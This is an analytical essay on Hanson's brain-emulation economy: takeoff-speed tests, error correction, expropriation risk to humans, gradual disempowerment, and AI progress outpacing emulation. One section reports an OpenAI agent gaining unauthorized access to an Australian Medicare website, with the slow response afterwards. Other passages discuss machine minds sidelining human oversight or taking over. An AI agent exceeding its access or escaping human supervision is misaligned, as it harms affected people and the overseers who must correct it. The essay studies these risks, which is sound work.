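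Progress in the technology might give earlier warning than economic statistics. On the book's website, Hanson says this depends on which of the three enabling technologies is ready last. If it is computers, people will see a broad transition coming. If it is scanning, they will see a narrow one coming. If it is the models of brain cells, the transition will be narrow and will take people by surprise.

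This is plausible, because anyone can follow the falling price of computers, but it may be hard to tell how close a cell model is to working until an em wakes up and talks. Hanson recommends speeding up work on cell models, which would make a surprise less likely but might also bring ems sooner.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for whether powerful AI would arrive gradually. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A slow takeoff would give people several years of obviously unusual growth before the fastest changes.

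Kokotajlo, in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, requires the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling begins. If the four-year doubling only had to finish first, the requirement would rule out nothing, because a steadily growing economy always reaches twice its level of four years ago before it reaches twice its level of one year ago.

On Kokotajlo's reading, Hanson's 2041 path fails the test. The first one-year doubling runs from about the middle of 2044 to the middle of 2045, and output grows by only 55% in the four years before it. But the result is sensitive to the details. The table applies the same formula to monthly doubling, counting the transition from the first 6% effect until growth is halfway to its new rate:

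| Next growth mode | Length of transition | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.3 weeks | about 6 years | 55% | Fast |
| Doubles every month | about 5 years | 55% | Fast |
| Doubles every month | nearly 10 years | 2.2-fold | Slow |

The last case, which is as gradual as the industrial revolution, passes only narrowly. If the economy starts from 3% growth instead of 6%, output almost exactly doubles in those four years. Hanson has given both five years and "ten years or less" for the transition, so his forecast could pass or fail.

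A slower final growth rate also means a longer warning. If output eventually doubled every 2.3 weeks, the first one-year doubling would begin about two and a half years after the end of the first affected year. If output eventually doubled every month, and the transition were equally gradual, that gap would be nearly six years.

Kokotajlo also applied the test to history, replacing the one-year and four-year doublings with n-year and 4n-year doublings. He found only two apparent cases of a fast takeoff, both around the rise of farming. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 B.C., having never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 B.C., and he thinks an earlier doubling within 24,000 years is unlikely, though the records are sparse. The industrial revolution was slow by this test. These results fit Hanson's finding that farming arrived abruptly and industry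 gradually, but they confirm it only weakly because most of the data comes from the same DeLong series.

Growth might give less warning than the test suggests. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into what AI produces and what everything else produces. The AI part can grow for years while still too small to affect the total, and then soon dominate it.

In a reply under the post, a commenter, apparently Christiano, calculates the growth rate that separates slow takeoff from fast if AI output simply adds to human output. Suppose AI output triples every year. In the year it rises from 100% to 300% of human output, total output doubles. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output, so the total had already doubled. Takeoff is therefore slow if AI output grows less than threefold a year and fast if it grows more.

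Em output that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold a year, far beyond that line. Six months before matching human output, it would be only 1.6% as large. This is the extreme case, since it assumes that em production grows at full speed from the start and that neither economy helps the other. The reply's author expects some help between the economies and thinks it could slow takeoff considerably. He had raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but put nearly all of that probability on cases close to the line, which is where Hanson's gradual versions fall.

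Yudkowsky objected to using output at all. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of their debate, he expects world output to stay on trend until a superintelligent AI suddenly ends the world. He argues that regulation keeps new inventions from showing up in economic statistics. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is "bureaucratic time", so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little.

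This objection is weaker against Hanson's scenario than against Christiano's general claim, because the em economy consists of enormous numbers of ems doing paid work and could hardly grow without showing up in measured output. But Yudkowsky also doubts that people would respond well even to an obvious warning, and cites the slow building of vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic. That doubt does apply to Hanson's scenario, since several years of strange growth would help only if governments used them to correct mistakes.

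### How quickly people responded in 2026

A recent case gives some idea of how many times the economy could double during an ordinary human response. In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) counts 84 days from the first access on 18 June to OpenAI's email to the government on 10 September. An economy that doubled every month would double nearly three times in that period.

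Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline from documents that the government released in November. It puts the access early on 19 June, Australian time. The last column of the table shows how much an economy that doubled every month would have grown since then:

| Event | Date in Australia | Days since access | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August | 54 | 3.4-fold |
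| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 | 6.6-fold |
| The agency takes the website offline | 15 September | 88 | 7.5-fold |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 | 8-fold |
| Australia announces it publicly | 24 September | 97 | 9-fold |

The date of the public announcement comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

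Most of the delay came before the government knew about the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and another 29 to report it. Its emailed report then sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. After reading it, the agency needed about four days to confirm the problem and take the website offline.

None of these steps required waiting for anything physical. If kilo-ems had done all the work at their own speed, the 88 days would have shrunk to about two hours, during which output would have grown by only 0.2%. An em economy could therefore respond to this kind of mistake far faster than ours does, even relative to its doubling time.

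Faster em reviewers would finish the search sooner, but for roughly the same total cost. OpenAI's search for such incidents, which used its own models, was costing more than $500,000 a day and occupied about 7,000 specialized processors, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

Speed also would not help with a mistake that nobody was looking for. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not reported it. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also said it had learned that it was better to notify people with partial information.

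OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents. According to a government employee's email quoted in Information Age, the company would publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Twelve business days is usually 16 calendar days, in which an economy that doubles every month would grow by 44%. For incidents that affect other organizations, as this one did, Tom's Hardware describes a slower track with no fixed deadline, on which OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

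Changing the law takes much longer. The Australian government was considering mandatory reporting and planned to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Even if it did so on the first day of that year, 196 days would have passed since the breach, and output doubling monthly would have grown more than 80-fold.

### What fast minds could hurry

Ems could correct mistakes in software, law and policy at their own speed. Hanson expects that they could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, or every 0.3 seconds for a kilo-em. If an em's training went wrong, its owner could go back to an earlier copy almost at once. Kilo-ems could hold a year-long public inquiry in under nine hours, while output grew by less than 1%.

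But an inquiry also needs evidence. Kilo-ems could quickly test a new contract or new software on one another, because the results would depend on what ems did. A test of how fast a cooling pipe corrodes would still take as long as it does today. If it took two months, a kilo-em would experience the wait as 167 years. The em that ordered the test would normally have retired before it ended.

Physical repairs would have the same problem. A replacement part that took an hour to cross the city would take six weeks in a kilo-em's experience. A new building that took robots three months to put up, at the fast end of Binder's range, would take 250 subjective years, and the economy would double three times during construction.

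Fast growth would make some physical mistakes less serious. If plant and equipment grew as fast as output, at least seven-eighths of it would be new after three months. A city that had built bad cooling systems could build better ones, and the old ones would soon be a small part of the total. Hanson also expects equipment to become less durable, so much of it would need replacing anyway. Growth would not help if the damage spread beyond the faulty equipment or if builders kept using the same design.

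Humans might try to keep up by limiting how fast ems could run. Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely failures of em markets. But if he is right that mental speed adds little to growth, the economy would still double about every month under a speed limit, and ems held to human speed would have only that month to think between doublings, as humans would. Limits on copying or investment would give everyone more time, but they would be harder to enforce.

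Decisions that require human consent would be the slowest. A referendum, a human jury trial or the ratification of a treaty could easily last through several doublings of the economy. Ems could wait for the result while the problem grew, or go ahead without it. Hanson expected competition to push them toward going ahead. In IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that organizations would rely on fast machine minds in key positions, and that this "would marginalize slow bureaucratic human committees, regulators, and the like".

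Ems might then correct mistakes quickly, but humans would have little say in what counted as a mistake, and the corrections would not necessarily serve human interests. Humans could keep some influence by setting rules in advance and authorizing trusted ems to apply them. They would have to choose those ems carefully, because a human who reviewed their work once a week would have 19 subjective years of decisions to check each time.

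Humans would therefore have most of their usable time before fast growth began. Hanson told Klein that people should prepare now "rather than wait for clear signs". He suggested ensuring that everyone has assets or insurance, being ready to relax regulations so ems can develop nearby, and teaching children to be willing to move to the new civilization. These steps would help humans live through the transition and share in its wealth, but none would help them supervise it.

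## Would having many actors make mistakes recoverable?

An economy with many actors could recover from a mistake that ruined one firm, clan or city if the others could take over its work. Having many actors would help much less if they all made the same mistake. Humans would be the most exposed, because they could not restore themselves from a saved copy or earn back any property they lost.

### The argument from competition

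The optimistic argument starts from Hanson's picture of many competing clans, firms and cities:

1. Each makes its own choices, so a bad choice mainly harms whoever made it.
2. Rivals can see what went wrong and avoid repeating it.
3. Customers and investors move to those rivals, which soon make up the lost output.
4. Nobody, therefore, has to get a design right the first time.

Fast growth strengthens the argument. If a city that produced 1% of world output failed completely, and the rest of the economy kept doubling every month, it would make up the loss in about 11 hours, compared with about 11 weeks at today's pace. Losing half of world output would set the economy back by a month instead of 15 years. These figures assume that the rest of the economy can grow without the part that failed, which would be wrong if that part made most of the world's chips.

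Rivals also have to find out about a failure before they can learn from it, and firms often have reasons to keep quiet. Australian officials learned of the 2026 Medicare breach only because OpenAI told them. Some faults take time to appear. If use of a new cooling system doubled every month with the economy and its first units failed after three months, eight times as many would be running by then.

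### Flaws that every clan shares

About a thousand clans would do most of the work, but they might all run on much the same emulation software. Suppose a software fault has a 1% chance of disabling any given clan. If the clans used a thousand independent systems, about ten would fail and the other 990 could replace them. If they all used the same system, there would be a 99% chance that nothing happened and a 1% chance that every clan failed at once. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a failure of the shared system would leave no clan to take over.

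Copies within a clan would share even more, including their temperament and many of their blind spots, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

Ems would be similar enough that one clan would find it hard to pull ahead, but that similarity would also make them all vulnerable to the same computer virus or harmful change to their minds.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that much of the danger depends on computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but more likely to destabilize world politics if attackers can easily steal it. Theft would matter more than it does today because a group could fill seized computers with copies of itself and use those copies to seize more.

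Security also affects whether developers should share their work. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if owners can secure their computers, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favor open research and open-source software, because there are some arguments that good security is possible.

They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest scanning brains before anyone fully understands them, which would mean more emulations at the start. That would strengthen the argument from competition, because a larger first group would depend less on any one emulation.

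### The price of caution

Competition corrects mistakes that hurt the firm making them, but it is much worse at correcting mistakes that hurt others, and it can put careful firms at a disadvantage.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies that insist on strict human oversight of AI may become uncompetitive. The pressure to relax oversight would be stronger in an economy that doubled every month. A firm that stopped expanding for a month to test a new design would be half the size of an otherwise identical rival that kept expanding. At today's growth rate, it would be only 0.4% smaller.

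The careful firm would benefit if its rival's untested design then failed. But the failure would have to come soon and hurt the rival itself. If the harm took a year to appear, or fell mainly on humans outside the city, the careless firm might end up buying the careful one.

A rule that made every firm run the same tests would remove this disadvantage, but it would need to be enforced in every city that competed for the same business.

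### Losses that growth cannot replace

Recovering quickly from a failed city depends on most other cities surviving. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few very large cities, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that this would make ems extremely vulnerable in war, since a few big bombs might destroy their whole population. The article also suggests that fast minds might find ways to deal with threats such as nuclear weapons before they became uncontrollable.

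Ems could keep backups outside the cities, but a backup is useless without a computer and power to run it. If a war destroyed 99.9% of industry, industry would need ten months to regain its former size, even if what remained could start doubling monthly at once. It probably couldn't, because it would lack many of the factories it needed.

Humans would live away from the cities and might escape if the cities were bombed, but most of what they owned would be in them. Economic growth could not bring back anyone who died.

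### What would protect human property

The argument from competition is hardest to defend in the case of humans. Since they could no longer live on wages, they would depend on the capital they owned when the emulation economy began. If they lost it, they would have almost nothing to bargain with.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of the new world. He repeats the passage in *Caplan on Age of Em* (2016), his reply to Caplan's review. He writes that ems might be reluctant to rob or kill humans if both groups relied on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if ems kept many direct social ties to humans.

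Hanson made a similar argument in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. Nobody fears that short people will murder tall people in their sleep, because people of all heights trade with, befriend and marry one another. Wars happen between largely separate nations and ethnic groups. He concluded that robots well integrated into our economy would be unlikely to exterminate us.

The legal part of this hope is more convincing. Many ems would retire to slow speeds and live on savings, as humans would. If working ems could legally seize the savings of idle humans, retired ems would have reason to fear they would be next. But a government could single out humans. Governments have often confiscated one minority's property while protecting everyone else's.

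Social ties between ems and humans would be harder to keep up. A kilo-em could finish a century-long career in about five weeks, so most ems who remembered life as a human would soon have retired. A ten-minute phone call with a human would last about a week for a kilo-em unless the em slowed down. Humans would live outside the em cities. The two groups might therefore come to resemble the separate nations that Hanson says fight wars.

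*Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, is more optimistic. It says humans would do quite well if they owned some capital, didn't lose too much of it to theft or clever maneuvering, and didn't have too many children. It suggests these risks are not very large.

Growth would make partial losses easier to recover from. If someone lost 99% of their wealth and the rest doubled every month, they would be back to the original amount in less than seven months, but someone who lost everything would stay at zero. To recover from a theft, humans would therefore need to have some wealth left and courts that still protected it.

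### Caplan's calculation

Caplan thinks Hanson's hope fails because ems live so fast. He argues that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

The formula is simple:

chance of expropriation = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the risk in each generation and *n* is the number of generations. With *p* at 0.5%, the cumulative risk reaches 40% after about 102 generations. But if ems run at exactly 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasts 25 subjective years, only 40 generations pass in a calendar year. The cumulative risk is then about 18% after one year and 33% after two.

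Caplan's figure requires ems to run about 2,550 times faster than humans, or generations to last about ten subjective years. That speed is within Hanson's range. At 4,000 times human speed, the highest typical speed he allows, the risk in one year would be 55%.

The bigger problem is that the formula treats the risk as constant and independent, as if each generation rolled the same dice again. The table shows how much this matters. In every row, the first generation has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans:

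| Risk in later generations | Total after 40 generations | Total after 102 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 18% | 40% |
| Halves every ten generations | 7% | 7% |
| Doubles every ten generations | 66% | Almost certain |
| 5% chance that it is always 10%, otherwise always zero | 5% | 5% |

The last row describes someone who thinks em society will be either safe or dangerous for humans but doesn't know which. If humans are still secure after many generations, the society is probably the safe kind, so the total never exceeds 5%.

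In a later post on Econlib, Caplan argues that the risk would probably rise. Within a few generations, ems would develop a separate identity and social network. They would also vastly outnumber humans, who would hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. The risk could fall instead if each generation of ems grew up under property laws that had already lasted for centuries of subjective time. No evidence yet shows which possibility is closest to the truth.

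Caplan's warning applies to the human-like ems that Hanson describes, but he expects a safer outcome because he thinks people would choose to copy humble, obedient workers. He believes humans would stay in charge of politics and business if ems were that robot-like. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson quotes him as saying that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions the copies woke up in. Hanson replied that he could find no good reason to expect ems so docile that they lacked human personalities.

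Hanson did not dispute the 40% figure. He replied that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could, since "a reasonable hope" was not the same as "don't worry". He wrote that he could offer few guarantees, and that even if humans survived the year or two of the em era, he could say little about what might happen afterward.

In his counter-reply on Econlib, Caplan said his argument implied that ems would probably wipe out biological humans within a year, and he asked, "Is my argument wrong? If so, why?" That conclusion goes too far, since 40% is less than an even chance and losing property is not the same as dying. But Hanson's reply had given no reason to think the risk was lower than Caplan's figure.

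A 2016 review on the Bayesian Investor blog makes a similar complaint about how Hanson's book handles superintelligent software. The reviewer writes that Hanson treats it as unlikely but doesn't say what people should do about modest probabilities of huge risks.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could lose control without ems seizing anything. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system sought power. These systems serve people partly because voting and consumer choice give people some control, and partly because the systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Nobody has seen how they would behave without that need. The closest example is a state that lives on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to its citizens.

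In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, humans stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. This is close to Hanson's picture of humans as retirees. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

A solar-powered em economy could reach that point within months, because ems would want the land where humans live and grow food. Human landowners could sell their land at a very high price, but humans without land would still need food.

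Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution would protect people if another failed. If governments supported everyone who had lost their wages, people would depend on the state just as it stopped needing them. The same problem would affect the sharing arrangements that Hanson recommends for humans without capital. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment.

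The paper is about AI in general. Its arguments about work, taxes and soldiers apply fully to ems, but its argument about culture applies less well. In the past, a very harmful idea could spread only so far before it ruined the communities that held it. AI systems could keep such an idea alive without human believers. Ems would have human minds, so ideas that ruined human lives would often ruin theirs too.

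In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson replies that humans would still own capital after they stopped earning wages. Competition might push AI wages down to subsistence, so most of the remaining income would go to human owners. Hanson expects em wages to fall this way too, so the reply fits his scenario well, as long as courts keep enforcing human ownership. Davidson thinks the more likely danger is that a few humans end up with most of the power, or that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. He guesses that everyone losing power to properly aligned AI is ten times less likely.

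Davidson also argues that people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged. By then they would understand it better, have powerful AI to help them and have strong reasons to act. This is a good reply if the process takes decades, but the whole em era might last only a year or two. In addition, the helpers would be ems with interests of their own.

Davidson doubts that leaders would compete until they all lost control, because a few governments and AI companies should be able to reach an agreement. A thousand clans would find that much harder, so having many actors makes this mistake harder to correct. When Davidson tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms.

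In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. He thinks they give too little weight to organized resistance and to differences between countries. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, for example, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. He expects the United States, Europe and China to follow different paths.

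Resistance of this kind might well change how ems arrived. It would work best early, because a strike is useless once employers no longer need the strikers. A country that kept ems out could preserve its institutions for a while, but its economy would soon be tiny compared with an em economy that doubled every month. Jedlička warns that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict, so resistance might lead to a war from which nobody could recover.

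Other critics question whether a loss of influence would be a mistake. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett notes that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, as the aristocracy did during the industrial revolution, and that few people now regret the aristocracy's decline. The comparison works better for ems than for other AI, because ems would be much like people. But aristocrats who lost their land could still find work in the new economy, while most humans in an em economy could not.

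### Which mistakes could be corrected, and by whom

Ems would do most of the correcting, and they would usually begin with mistakes that harmed ems:

| Mistake | Who could correct it | What could make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| A firm uses a faulty design | The firm or its rivals | Every rival adopts the design before the fault appears |
| Attackers steal computing time | Owners and em police | The attackers add copies faster than the defenders can remove them |
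| A war destroys one city | The surviving cities | The war spreads to most of the others |
| Courts fail to stop a theft from some humans | Courts, under pressure from other owners | Humans lose all their property or their legal protection |
| Humans slowly lose political influence | Humans at first, later only willing ems | Ems no longer need human consent and see no reason to ask for it |

Humans could correct the mistakes in the last two rows only while they still had property, votes or useful work. After that, they would depend on the goodwill of ems. Ems might return stolen property or let humans vote again, so the loss need not be permanent, but humans could not force them to do either.

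Having many actors therefore weakens the single-shot premise for technology. Engineers could get the first thousand ems wrong and try again. But humans might have only one chance, before fast growth begins, to set the rules that protect them.

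## Does the forecast still apply now that AI is ahead of brain emulation?

Most of Hanson's argument about growth applies to AI as well as to ems, but much of his argument about society does not. On the book's website, Hanson writes that other AI would be "less than halfway" to human abilities when ems arrived, which would leave a long period of demand for em labor. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, while no one has yet made a convincing emulation of even a fly.

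### Where Hanson's estimate came from

Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, he describes returning to a conference in his old field. He guessed that the field had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up, and the few veterans he asked roughly agreed.

Dividing twenty years by those shares gives 200 to 400 years for the whole distance. So Hanson wrote in *The Age of Em* that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI would probably take longer. If ems arrived in a century, AI would have covered another 25% to 50% of the distance by then.

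Hanson kept asking experts until 2017. Their answers ranged from less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand to 20% for natural language processing, and two experts said programs for solving constraint problems had matched or passed humans twenty years earlier. He sensibly asked about each field as people had defined it at the start, because a field defined in hindsight tends to include whatever succeeded. But he had only about 15 answers, and the calculation assumes that progress continues at the same rate.

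AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same calculation to a larger survey from 2016:

| Respondents | Answers | Median years from 2020 to human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |

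Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years' experience, and the table suggests that this explains part of the difference. But 67% of the 2016 respondents said progress was accelerating. In an accelerating field, the average rate over the last twenty years is lower than the current rate, so the veterans' longer experience would have led them to underestimate future progress.

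### How fast AI has moved since

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a system can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, which tests AI systems, put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. The increase is more than 250-fold in about three years. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, task length doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since.

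These tasks come mostly from programming and related work, where AI is strongest. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI is further from human level in most other areas, though it extrapolates to a "digital worker" able to do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s. Nobody can say exactly what fraction of the distance to human level AI has covered, and robots still struggle with much that people find easy. But an estimate of several centuries is no longer believable for office work, which is what most ems would do. Brain emulation could still come before human-level AI, as in Hanson's scenario, but only if AI progress stalled for a long time or emulation advanced very quickly.

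### What neuroscientists can map and model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. An emulation must produce them through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail.

Researchers start with a connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, announced a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, made by Google, the Janelia Research Campus and partners. It took about a decade and covers more than 166,000 neurons, as Leong (2026) reports in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. Larger brains are much further behind:

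| Animal | Neurons | Most complete map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Whole nervous system of a male, brain of a female | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Very small clinical samples |

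The last column matters because a wiring map does not show how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds. Researchers have to measure both in living animals or infer them from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem. No experiment has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

Even so, simple models built from wiring maps reproduce some behavior. Worm models with simulated bodies can make basic movements. A model of the whole fly brain correctly predicts which circuits respond when a fly tastes sugar or needs to groom itself. These models mostly leave out learning and the many chemicals that change how neurons behave.

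### The claim of an uploaded fly

On 8 March 2026, the head of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, claimed in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that its virtual fly was "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behavior accuracy (Andregg, 2026).

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, explains how it works. Events in a virtual world activate the model's sensory neurons. The model, which has about 140,000 simplified neurons, computes how the activity spreads. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The new position changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats every 15 milliseconds.

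A real fly has more than 1,000 such command neurons. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body, and they describe the activity in the simulated fly's visual system as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects behavior. The simulated fly can't learn or get hungry. Eon warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

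Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that most of the behavior comes from the body model. If the controllers can already produce walking, almost any signal, even random noise, can trigger it. Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a model of the 302 neurons of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly body. The fly walked once they had trained a network to translate between the two.

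Brunton's team wrote that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, but a reviewer of the paper noted that the team had not tested this. Another reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have helped. The experiment still shows that realistic walking is poor evidence of a faithful brain model. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*).

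Carboncopies proposes a better test of whether activity inside the model matches activity inside a living fly, and whether the model has a particular animal's memories. Hanson's forecast depends on emulations passing the second part, because an employer who copies a good lawyer needs that lawyer's knowledge and habits.

### How far away a human em is

According to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it is increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

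Cost is one reason for the gap. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome and costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing.

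Running an em would also be expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3 to 4 million operations a second. If human neurons need the same, one em would take roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, about a hundred times what Binder assumed for an AI worker, and its memory would fill 4,500 to 9,000 of the leading AI chips of 2025. Hanson's economy needs cheap ems, so computers would have to improve a great deal after the first em was built.

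AI could shorten the wait for brain emulation. In International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, the biologist Gerry Rubin recalls that researchers mapping the worm in the early 1970s gave up on computers after two years and traced neurons by hand with colored markers. AI now does most of the tracing, and people correct it. If AI eventually makes the corrections too, that could eliminate the largest part of the Wellcome estimate.

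But AI good enough to solve the remaining problems in neuroscience would probably be good enough to do many of the jobs Hanson expected ems to do. The first human ems might then enter an economy where competition from AI already determines wages, and few employers would need them.

### What Hanson says now

Hanson is still involved with brain emulation. In 2026, he gave a talk that used the full title of his book *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico, and Andregg thanked him in the announcement as one of Eon's advisers.

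AI Impacts summarized Hanson's older reasons for expecting slow AI progress. He argued that innovation mostly comes from many small steps, that the AI boom at the time did not look different from earlier ones, and that people had little reason to think human-level AI was five years away without a clear idea of how much progress was still needed.

The METR figures support the first of these claims better than the others. Task length has grown fairly steadily from one model to the next, without the single great leap that Hanson doubted would happen. But steady progress can still be fast, and doubling every four months is an eightfold gain each year. Ems are therefore less likely to be the first human-level machine intelligence than they seemed in 2018, when Hanson gave his scenario at least a 5% chance.

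### What carries over to AI

Like an em, a trained AI model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Hanson's 2001 growth model covers any machine that can do a worker's job, so its results don't depend on brain emulation.

The main difference is that the change would begin more slowly with AI. An em could do all of the scanned person's mental work from its first day, while AI is taking over some tasks years before others. The tasks AI can't do would hold growth back for a while, as Aghion and colleagues' "weak links" argument suggests. People would also have more time to notice problems while employers still needed human workers.

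The case for monthly doubling is no stronger with AI than with ems. Binder's doubling time of ten to eleven months already assumes AI and robots, not ems. AI workers would probably need less computing than ems, but this would speed up growth only a little, because robots and data centers together make up only about 2% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Machinery and power plants would take just as long to build.

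**Resistance to redesign.** Hanson assumed that engineers could copy brain emulations but not usefully redesign them. That assumption does not carry over to AI, because companies regularly retrain and replace their models. An AI economy could therefore improve its workers as well as add more of them. 80,000 Hours describes a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI, so that three to five years of progress in AI methods take less than one. That would speed up research more than construction.

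It would also weaken Hanson's case for many independent actors. In Yudkowsky's terms, each improvement could lead to more improvements, so a leading company might pull further ahead. An AI economy may also start with less variety than Hanson expected. He forecast about a thousand leading clans, each made up of copies of a different person, while a few companies now train the most capable AI models. If millions of workers are copies of one model, they will share its faults. Rivals can still catch up by hiring away researchers or working out the same methods, so a single winner is far from certain.

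A company that finds a fault in its AI model can retrain it and replace every copy, while Hanson's em owners could not fix a flaw in an em's character this way. But retraining can introduce new faults, so the old version's good record is only limited evidence that the new one is reliable.

An em would want roughly what the scanned person wanted, and people who knew that person could predict how it would behave. AI trained on human writing may sound human without having human motives. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably make up an answer, while an emulation would remember the event or say it couldn't.

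AI workers that wanted no leisure, savings or retirement would leave more output for investment, so growth could be somewhat faster than with ems, depending on how much their owners spent. They might also act together more easily. Hanson expected copies of an em to quarrel, but AI copies may have no private ambitions to cause conflict, and their owner can restart them from the same file without their consent. This makes Shulman's large, loyal groups more plausible for AI than for ems.

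This unity would make the model easier to supervise if its aims were good, but if they were subtly wrong, no copy would have a different character that might lead it to object. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether ems could help here by providing many copies of trusted people during the critical years. On the timetable above, ems would arrive too late unless AI slowed down.

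Hanson hoped ems would respect human property because they would share laws and personal ties with humans. An AI system has no relatives and will not need a pension, so neither reason applies directly.

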